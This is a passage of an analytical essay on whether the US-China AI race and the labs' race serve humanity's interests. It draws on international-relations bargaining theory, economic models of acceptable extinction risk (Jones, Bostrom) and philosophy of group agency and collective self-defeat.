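In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explains how states that want only to keep what they have can end up in an arms race. No authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their promises, so each must provide for its own safety. But many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and any navy large enough to do that could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British leaders saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

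Governments can also enter a race because they overlook an option. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not consider the possibility that neither would build. An argument for racing that compares only an American victory with a Chinese one likewise omits the possibility that neither country races.

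Trusting a rival is less risky for a state that could survive being cheated. When the United States debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Americans disagree about China and AI in much the same way. If a lead of a few months brings only better products, the United States could try a pact and speed up again if China broke it, but a broken pact might be fatal if such a lead could let one state disarm the other.

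Jervis adds that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and a foreign government watching the data centre from outside can't tell which use is intended.

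### When a state wants more than safety

Fear explains the whole race only if neither side wants much besides safety. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Randall Schweller argues that theories of international politics had neglected revisionist states, which want to change the existing order in their favour. Such a state may join the stronger side in a conflict for a share of the spoils, even if nobody threatens it. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser accepts that states with compatible goals can end up competing or at war, but he allows for what he calls greedy states, which want to expand even when their security doesn't require it. Reassuring a greedy state will not end a race, and restraint may encourage that state to expand.

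A greedy state has good reason to claim that it is only defending itself, so its rivals may not recognise that it is greedy. They may also mistake a frightened state for a greedy one. Rivals can also be of different types. Rynning and Ringsmose, in *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist*, criticise modern realists for tending to assume that states either all accept the existing order or all want to overturn it.

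The existing order in AI is particularly hard to define. Two countries can agree to respect a border, but an agreement to develop AI more slowly would also tend to preserve whatever lead one of them has. They could sincerely disagree about whether such an agreement provides stability, as the leader might say, or is meant to keep the follower down.

### When only the lead matters

A state that cares about relative gains judges an outcome partly by how well its rival does. Suppose two states have the payoffs of the two labs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 47 if both pace and 36 if both race, while a lone racer gets 72.5 and the other gets 9.1. Suppose also that each state subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own.

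| Fraction of the rival's payoff subtracted | Gain to each from pacing together | Gain from cheating while the rival paces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.4 |

In the last row, each state cares only about the difference between them, so whatever one gains the other loses, and no agreement can benefit both. In the middle row, an agreement would still help both states, but it would help them less, and they would be more tempted to break it.

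No government is likely to care only about its lead all the time. One that did would not mind a catastrophe that destroyed it and its rival equally. Concern for relative gains therefore better explains why governments refuse to share chips or give up a lead than why they would accept a serious danger to themselves.

### What the two governments say they want

American officials describe AI as a contest to be won. In July 2025, the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which calls for global dominance in AI on the grounds that the leading country will set standards and gain economic and military advantages. Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that the future of AI would be won by building, not by worrying about safety. In May, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous.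 Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. A government can want to dominate its rivals and also fear being dominated by them, and both motives lead it to race.

Trump has since rejected binding international limits. On 19 November 2026, he told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He added that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management.

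Chinese leaders talk much more about cooperation. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance* reports that Beijing is promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and wants countries to work together through the United Nations. These proposals would give China a larger part in writing the rules. Xi's support for open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, would also weaken American companies' hold on the market. China could therefore make the same proposals whether it wanted to make the world safer or just to reduce the American lead.

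China's response to the slowdown proposals of September 2026 shows how concern about relative position can undermine an appeal to common danger. Amodei wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation. In the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to evade the ban, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He considered a Chinese lead a grave danger to the United States and the world. The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

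Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was milder. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports his view that confrontation and "vicious competition" would serve "no one's interest". This is close to saying that the race harms everybody, but Guo used it to criticise the proposal to slow down. Beijing had rejected only a slowdown that came with limits on China alone.

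### The case that somebody has to win

If superintelligence will decide who governs the world, a country may be right to race even at considerable risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a larger military advantage than American-led forces had over Iraq in 1991. A dictator who controlled it might never lose power, because machines would replace the soldiers and police who can refuse an order. He thinks China could still win, because it can build power stations quickly and could steal the leading American models.

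He also thinks a lead would make AI safer. If the United States were a year or two ahead, it could stop at the most dangerous stage to work on control, but a two-month lead would be too short for this. Once China saw it could not win, he would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting American terms.

On this view, a slowdown could harm outsiders if it allowed a worse government to win. Describing the race as humanity's failure to agree would then be wrong, because people disagree about which government should have the power. The argument requires American rule to be better than the alternative, though not necessarily good. It also requires the winner to keep control of its AI, and Tegmark's main objection is that the winner probably would not. Many people outside the United States would also be reluctant to trust any single country with that much power.

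China may not be trying to win the contest Aschenbrenner describes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that it was racing to AGI. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council published in August 2025, focuses on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. According to The Korea Times, Chinese models were by some measures as capable as American ones by September 2026.

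If Chinese leaders mainly want useful AI now, an American sprint for military dominance might still draw them into a race to superintelligence. Until that happened, the two countries would compete for markets, chips and influence, which are worth less than permanent rule over the world and justify much less risk.

### Why opponents can still make a deal

States with opposed aims can nevertheless share an interest in avoiding a costly fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments ever go to war when they could agree beforehand on roughly what the war would decide and save the cost. Suppose that two states dispute $100. A war would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning everything, so it is worth

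0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30

to either side. Both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let p be the first state's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to the first and second state as shares of the prize. If the states are not fond of gambling and can divide the prize freely, both prefer peace whenever the first state gets a share between p − a and p + b. Each may want all $100 and care nothing for the other.

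Fearon therefore denies that rational states can be in Deadlock over war. Oye's advice to look for Deadlock could still apply to arms races and AI. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, but an AI race may also produce something both want. When L was 20 in the earlier example, the labs gained more from the faster technology than they lost from the danger, so they had nothing to gain from agreeing to slow down. If the United States and China see the race that way, Fearon's argument gives them no reason to slow down. They could still agree to prevent outcomes that are bad for both, such as a war that begins because one side misreads an accident.

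### What makes such deals fail

One obstacle is that each government knows things about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal. If both states in the $100 example are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division can satisfy them both. Fearon's historical case is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia refused to make real concessions because its leaders thought Japan too weak to attack. Japan's leaders knew that their army was much better than the Russians believed, but the Russians had no reason to take their word for it, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A government with a secret AI system for breaking into military networks would have the same difficulty, because demonstrating the system to prove what it can do would show its rival what to repair.

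A shift in power causes a different problem, even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose the two states now dispute $100 a year for ten years. War still costs each of them $20, once, and the winner takes all the remaining money. If they are equally strong, fighting in the first year is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $20 = $480 to each. Both prefer an equal split, which is worth $500 to each.

But suppose that one of them is about to acquire an AI that will reduce its rival's chance of winning to 10% from the second year. The rival could then expect only 0.1 × 900 − 20 = $70 from fighting, and the stronger state would not have to leave it more than that. Even if the rival got the whole $100 in the first year, waiting would bring it only $170, while fighting at once would bring it $480. Both states would rather keep the equal split, but the rising one cannot bind itself to keep to it once it can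 demand more. Fearon points out that the declining state in such a case fears the peace it would have to accept, and not necessarily an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies his reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one country completes it, mainly because of this inability to make binding promises.

Some deals fail because they would give a rival a new source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. AI chips pose a similar problem. If the United States sold its best chips to China in return for a promise of restraint, China would be in a stronger position if it later broke the promise.

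Lack of trust is a weaker explanation by itself. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) quotes the cybersecurity executive John Strand, who says that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy" will do it too. This is a trust game, and Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states in such a game would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. If the United States and China keep racing after they have talked, either at least one of them would keep racing even if the other slowed down, or neither can prove that it would slow down too. Jervis adds that even honest talks might fail because today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

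Fearon also treats each state as a single decision-maker. He leaves out wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer, although he considers such wars very important in practice. A president who gains prestige from a national lead in AI may similarly reject a bargain that would benefit most citizens.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical, except that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI" dialogue. The American name is misleading, because Trump had begun to call all AI "super intelligence".

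American officials didn't present this as the end of the race. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that "our interests will not always coincide."

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in China's official account, Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes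 a broader agreement on safety management but gives no details of the guardrails.

If Fearon is right, rivals should be able to reach agreements of this kind. An incident channel could prevent a war that neither country wants, and shared testing methods could help each avoid accidents at home. Neither government has to give up its position or trust the other very far. But the announced terms don't limit how fast either country develops AI or let inspectors check what it is building. Alerts also depend on each government reporting honestly, and a government may prefer to hide an accident that reveals a secret capability.

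The two governments were still in open conflict over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In the same week, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A government that only wanted to keep dangerous technology away from China would have little reason to offer it later. The suggestion makes more sense if Trump wants both income from the chips and a lasting lead. If so, a slowdown that reduced the danger but also narrowed that lead might not appeal to him.

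## The view that fast development may serve most people

Most arguments against the AI race assume that people outside the labs would be better off if AI arrived more slowly. Defenders of fast development disagree. They expect AI to make people much richer and to cure diseases that will otherwise kill them, and they think gains this large could justify a considerable risk. In the earlier two-lab example, outsiders would prefer a race to mutual pacing if the race raised their gain from successful AI from 200 to more than 470. If faster AI could add that much, the race might be good for most people even though nobody planned it for their benefit.

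### When developers share the danger

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) describes the race as a trap. Matthew Barnett disputed this in a comment on the post on 11 May 2025. He argued that AI developers, unlike a factory owner whose pollution harms only people downstream, would suffer the harm themselves, because extinction would kill them too and wipe out their billions of dollars in shares. The main benefits, which he took to be higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would also reach people far beyond the winning lab. A lab weighing its own interests would then already take into account much of what matters to society. Barnett concluded that the explanation for the race is "epistemic, not game-theoretic", meaning that labs disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth is worth.

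This argument can work even if developers are completely selfish. Suppose faster AI would give every person, developers included, a benefit worth 5% of the value of their life. A selfish developer would refuse any chance of extinction above about 5%, and so would everyone else. But the argument weakens if developers expect an extra reward, as the founder in the earlier example did, or if they count only the danger they add themselves, on the grounds that their rivals will carry on anyway.

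Barnett later accepted that a slight lead can decide whether a company goes bankrupt or makes enormous profits, and that labs may take more risk as a result. But he doubted that the best pace for society is much slower than the present one. Export controls, tariffs and future regulation can hold AI back, and the politicians behind them may get credit at home while the whole world loses from the delay. A standard economic argument is that companies might also develop a technology too slowly because they receive only part of its value. A lab that helped to find a cheap cure for malaria would earn far less than the cure was worth to patients. Competition might correct a pace that would otherwise be too slow, or it might push labs well past the best pace. Barnett suggested looking at whether labs lobby for limits on everyone, which would be evidence that they want to slow down together.

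### How much danger growth is worth

Barnett relied on a model from the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), in which a planner who acts for everyone decides how long to use a powerful but dangerous AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of human extinction.

Another year of using the AI is worthwhile if the extra consumption (10%) is worth more than the added risk to life (1%). That is true as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6, so the planner should start using the AI. As people become richer, staying alive matters more to them relative to extra money, so the ratio rises. The planner should stop when it reaches 10.

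How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma):

| γ | Benefit from each doubling of consumption | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as from the doubling before | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as from the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
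| 3 | A quarter as much as from the doubling before | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If each year of use instead brings a 2% chance of extinction, the planner should stop at a ratio of 5. The ratio is already 6, so the planner should never start, for all three values of γ. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2% for illustration. Nobody can measure the danger precisely enough to choose between them, yet when γ is 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1%, and no chance if it is 2%.

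Jones's formula also implies that people with lower incomes should accept more risk from AI. When γ is 2, it puts the value of a year of life at 6 times annual consumption for an average American, but at only 2.5 times for someone who consumes half as much. At a 2% annual risk, the average American should reject the AI, while the poorer person should want it. Yet in the Quinnipiac survey, enthusiasm for AI rose with income. One possible reason is that Jones assumes AI would make everyone's consumption grow at the same rate, and poorer Americans may not expect that.

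### What longer lives change

In a second version of the model, all the danger comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people can expect to live for 100 years. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and life expectancy either stays the same or doubles to 200 years. Jones then calculates the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

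| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because money can improve a year of life only so much. Doubling people's lifespans justifies a risk of more than one in four. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer, so it can compensate for a larger risk of death than extra consumption can. The case for speed therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and on whether only dangerous AI could bring them.

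Jones notes that he leaves out safety research, which might make it better to wait until the danger falls. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow for pauses. After correcting an error in August 2025, he found that pausing was the best choice for some of the values he had tried.

### When delay also kills

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom is a philosopher who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, the early model of how teams in a race cut safety. He starts from the premise that the world without superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

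He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes that they can expect another 40 years on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes, it will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and with it a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

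This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies only to a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A patient might accept a very dangerous operation if today were the only chance to have it, but not if it would be much safer in a few years. Bostrom therefore also asks how long people should wait.

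Waiting costs lives, since with 40 years left on average about one person in 40 dies each year. But it also gives researchers time to make AI safer. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence, which is 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, which is 1/1,400. Let k be the rate at which research reduces the danger, about 0.105 if the danger falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's assumptions imply that people now alive should launch when the chance of catastrophe falls to

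(m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column from the formula.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Danger at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
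| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

People should accept a high risk when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, while a short wait is enough when research is very fast. This pattern holds when people's preferences change, although the waiting times differ. If a danger starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years when people discount future years of life by 3% a year. It shrinks to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, and grows to 8.4 years with the further assumption that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before.

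The best time also depends on a person's age and circumstances, so no single speed is best for everyone now alive. If the danger falls by 10% a year, the formula implies that someone who can expect only five more years should launch when it reaches 65%, while someone who can expect another 60 should wait until it reaches 13%. If the danger starts at 80%, the first person would wait about two years and the second about 17. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or miserable have reason to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

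In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström finds the acceleration Bostrom describes "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. If Bostrom's assumptions are right, Häggström, at 58, should want superintelligence sooner than most people do, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom acknowledges that people may disagree about the danger or care about others as well as themselves.

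Better medicine could also make it worth waiting much longer. Bostrom estimates that if a breakthrough reduced age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm people less than a ten-year delay would at present death rates. He thinks AI less capable than AGI could produce such a breakthrough. Tegmark's proposal to develop tool AI first rests on the same hope, and if it succeeded, the strongest reason for taking the larger risk would largely disappear.

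### Racing to the harbour, then stopping

Bostrom favors moving quickly to AGI and then slowing down before full deployment, rather than racing all the way to superintelligence. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to improve rapidly once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, research reduces the danger at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, then 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. If the danger in that scenario is 20% or 50% when AGI becomes available, the best choice is to pause for about 16 months before full deployment.

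Competition makes this plan difficult to follow. The leading lab would have to pause just when it was closest to winning, which is when Tan expects labs to speed up. Bostrom thinks a lab with a comfortable lead could use it up on extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A 16-month pause would therefore need cooperation from rivals. People can accept his whole case for reaching AGI quickly and still want a common rule for the last stage.

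Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move development into secret military projects, or become a permanent ban. Computing power might also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

In the discussion of Sharpe's post, Carl Shulman, who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, warned that if the United States paused early and alone, China would close the gap, and both countries would have less time for safety when it mattered most. Another commenter replied that China might slow down too, because it would feel less pressure or because it had been copying American models. Shulman thought this possible but less likely, and preferred an agreement between governments.

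### People now alive and people not yet born

The person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts for this analysis, counts only people who already exist. An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live, including people who will never be born if humanity dies out. The best speed for AI development can be very different under the two views.

Suppose again that the danger starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's assumptions then give the following results for two launch dates:

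| Launch after | Chance of catastrophe | Average years of life left for people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 years | 19% | About 910 |
| 50 years | 0.3% | About 430 |

People alive today do much better with the earlier launch, because about seven in ten of them would die during a 50-year wait. The later launch is much better for future generations, who would then be almost certain to exist. If humanity survives for even a few thousand years, those generations will include far more people than are alive now, so someone who counts everyone equally should be willing to wait for decades.

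Even a justified delay in developing superintelligence would have a limit, because a war or a pandemic could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs such dangers against the risk from superintelligence. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks than that.

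The loss to future generations limits Barnett's argument about shared danger. Developers have a personal reason to avoid extinction, since they would die along with everyone else now alive, but that reason doesn't account for any of that loss. Future generations are the most extreme outsiders because they can't vote, buy shares or bargain, and they would never exist if humanity went extinct.

Concern for the future doesn't always favour caution, however. In Jones's model, when γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but not longer lives, giving future generations more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also doubles lifespans, giving them more weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. This result depends on Jones's assumption that society must take the longer lives now or never have them. If society could wait for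 safer AI, a planner who cared about the distant future would lose little by waiting.

Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that it leaves out the unborn. Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long, pleasant lives for themselves, people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter thought that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics, but one worth examining separately. He also argued that it comes closer to how governments behave, since they spend much more on their present citizens than on storing nuclear waste safely for later centuries, and they often leave their successors large debts.

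That may describe governments accurately, but it doesn't settle what humanity's interests are. A fairly fast and dangerous launch could be in humanity's interests if "humanity" means the people alive today, but a disaster if it means everyone who could ever live, even if most of the living would gain from it on average. A dispute about how fast to develop AI can therefore be a conflict of interest between generations, even when nobody is trapped in a race or mistaken about the facts.

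### Who gets to take the gamble

Competing firms won't necessarily make the choice that is best for a planner. Jones's planner stops using the AI when the growth no longer justifies the danger, but in a race nobody is responsible for deciding when to stop. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, which extends his work, assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI and calls this "a big if!"

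In the two-lab example with L at 100, a race is better for outsiders than mutual pacing if it raises their gain from successful AI to 500, but much worse if the gain stays at 200. The labs race in either case, so if the race serves most people, it does so by luck.

Consent also matters, since a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the odds are excellent. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analogy leaves out the patient's wishes and gives the decision to a planner. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably have the final say in surgery, and that one can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the labs are already taking the risk and have never asked the rest of the world to agree. Most people in the polls would prefer AI to develop more slowly.

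Neither fast nor slow development can have everyone's consent, because everyone has to live with the same speed. A dying woman who would accept a 20% risk loses her chance if the world waits, and a healthy young man who would refuse has to face that risk if it doesn't. An elected government or an international agreement could at least weigh their claims against each other, which a company doesn't do when it goes ahead because its rivals might.

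## The view that humanity is not the kind of thing that can betray its interests

Humanity as a whole has no way of reaching a decision and carrying it out, so it can't weigh people's claims against each other as an elected government can. Some economists and philosophers hold that only people and organisations make decisions. They would therefore reject the claim that humanity is acting against its own interests, however dangerous AI is.

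### Why a society cannot be irrational

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no voting method that meets a few reasonable conditions can always turn individual rankings into a consistent ranking for the group. Suppose that three equally large groups of people rank three policies on AI:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
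| Group A | Race | Pace | Ban |
| Group B | Pace | Ban | Race |
| Group C | Ban | Race | Pace |

Group C would rather have no advanced AI, but if somebody is going to build it, they want their own country to have it first. Two of the three groups prefer racing to pacing, two prefer pacing to a ban, and two prefer a ban to racing. Whichever policy this society adopts, a majority would prefer a different one.

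A person with preferences like these would seem irrational. The economist James Buchanan replied in 1954 that it makes no sense to call a society irrational, because that treats it as a being apart from its members. Everyone in the example has a consistent ranking. Buchanan also saw an advantage in shifting majorities, since they keep any one group from winning permanently.

In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a 1962 chapter, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock judge collective decisions by the goals of the individuals who take part rather than by some goal of society's own. In a 1988 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Buchanan writes that the interests of individuals are the only ones that matter because no others exist. He objects to talk of the "national interest" on the same grounds.

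If he is right, the race can't harm humanity without harming particular people. Most critics of the race could accept that, because they are worried about people. The argument is just as awkward for supporters of racing, since America's interest in beating China must also consist of the interests of particular Americans, some of whom may be worse off if America wins.

### What a group needs before it can act

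Some groups do seem to act. Companies release AI models, and governments ban chip exports. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how groups can do this. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their view that any agent must have beliefs about the world, desires or preferences, and a capacity to process both and act on them. List and Pettit think companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can have all three.

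A group does not acquire consistent beliefs just because each of its members has them. Suppose the three directors of an AI company vote on whether to delay a new model:

| | Is the model dangerous? | Should we delay dangerous models? | Should we delay this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

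Each director is consistent, but the board as a whole has decided that the model is dangerous, that dangerous models should be delayed, and that this model should not be delayed. List and Pettit use cases like this to show that a group needs more than majority voting to be an agent. The board might vote only on the first two questions and accept whatever follows. The company will then delay the model even though two of its three directors oppose the delay. It will have a view of its own, in the sense that its procedures produced the view and its staff will act on it.

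Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, which make a useful checklist. An AI company has all of them, while humanity has at most fragments:

| Element | An AI company | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible purposes | Managers can drop one product and pursue another | People have many purposes, but nobody can set or change a common one |
| Members who go along | Employees follow the plan or leave | Most people have never seen a plan that they could follow or reject |
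| An authorised voice | The chief executive or the board speaks for the company | Nobody has authority to speak for everyone |
| A coherent voice | Procedures settle conflicts between the directors' views | No procedure settles conflicts between billions of views |
| A capacity for commitment | The company can sign a contract, and a court can enforce it | Nobody can make a promise on behalf of the species |

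The United Nations is the nearest thing to an exception, but its members are states, not people, and its Security Council can't bind the United States or China against their will because both have a veto. Pettit counts states as group agents, so the race has participants that can form aims and betray them, but humanity isn't one of them.

Humanity could become the kind of thing that can betray its interests. In *Humanity as a political subject in the Anthropocene*, Arias Maldonado (2019) asks how people might create a global political subject able to deal with environmental damage, and suggests that the goal of sustainability could unite them. He treats this subject as something people still have to build, so a person who already blames humanity for its choices is assuming that it exists.

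### Three meanings of "against humanity's interests"

People say that humanity eradicated smallpox, although governments, health workers and the World Health Organization did the work, and this misleads nobody. The claim about AI may be equally loose. Someone who makes it could mean any of three things:

1. The race defeats the aims of a collective agent called humanity.
2. The race is worse for every person than a slower pace would be.
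3. The race is worse on balance, when one adds up everyone's gains and losses.

On this view, humanity cannot act against its own interests because it is not an agent. A company, however, can act against its own aims. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so if racing makes that less likely, OpenAI is working against its mission.

The two-lab example shows that the other two can differ. L is again the labs' own further loss in a catastrophe, and each cell lists the payoff when both labs pace, followed by the payoff when both race.

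| Case | Each lab | Outsiders | Total | Is racing worse for everyone? | Is it worse in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 20 | 48.6, then 52 | 176, then −40 | 273.2, then 64 | No | Yes |
| L = 100 | 47, then 36 | 176, then −40 | 270, then 32 | Yes | Yes |
| L = 100, and racing raises outsiders' gain from AI to 500 | 47, then 36 | 176, then 200 | 270, then 272 | No | No |

In the last case, both labs are trapped and would like to get out, but the world as a whole benefits slightly because they don't. Being trapped in a race can therefore be bad for the labs without being bad for humanity.

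"Worse for every person" is a very demanding standard, because one person who gains makes it false. The middle row meets it only by treating all outsiders as alike, when they include shareholders and dying patients who would accept a large risk for the chance of a cure. Extinction would come close to meeting the standard, but some people would have enjoyed the benefits of AI and died of other causes first. Before the outcome is known, someone who values success as highly as the founder in the earlier example may still expect to gain from the race.

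"Worse on balance" is easier to satisfy, but it requires adding up gains and losses across people. Adding up money doesn't measure total welfare, because an extra thousand dollars matters more to a truck driver than to a billionaire. One also has to decide whether future generations count, which can reverse the answer. These choices matter little if the race is likely to end in extinction and waiting would prevent it, but they matter a great deal if the likely result is unemployment for some people and cheaper goods for others.

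An argument can shift from the third meaning to the second without any obvious mistake, because "humanity" seems to fit both the average and every single person. A writer might calculate that racing lowers people's expected welfare on average, then write that humanity will be worse off, then that we will all be worse off, and finally that nobody could want this. When L is 20, racing does lower the average, but the labs, which choose the pace, could still want it. An appeal to the interest that "we" all have in slowing down would therefore not persuade them.

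One sound argument leads from the third meaning to the second. When L is 20, outsiders could pay each lab 10 to slow down. Each lab would then get 58.6 instead of 52, and outsiders would get 156 instead of −40, so racing is worse for everybody than this bargain. Buchanan, who thought unanimous agreement was the proper test of an improvement, could accept that people had missed an opportunity. But billions of people would have to raise the money, each with a reason to leave it to the others, and many would resent paying a company to stop endangering them. Until somebody arranges the payment, the labs benefit from racing.

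### How people can defeat their own aims together

The philosopher Derek Parfit offers the best defence of the idea that people can collectively defeat themselves. In *Reasons and persons* (1984), he calls a theory about what to aim at "directly collectively self-defeating" if it is certain that, when everyone follows it successfully, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it successfully.

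Self-interest is such a theory in a prisoner's dilemma. Both suspects can follow it without miscalculating, and both then serve longer sentences than if both had ignored it.

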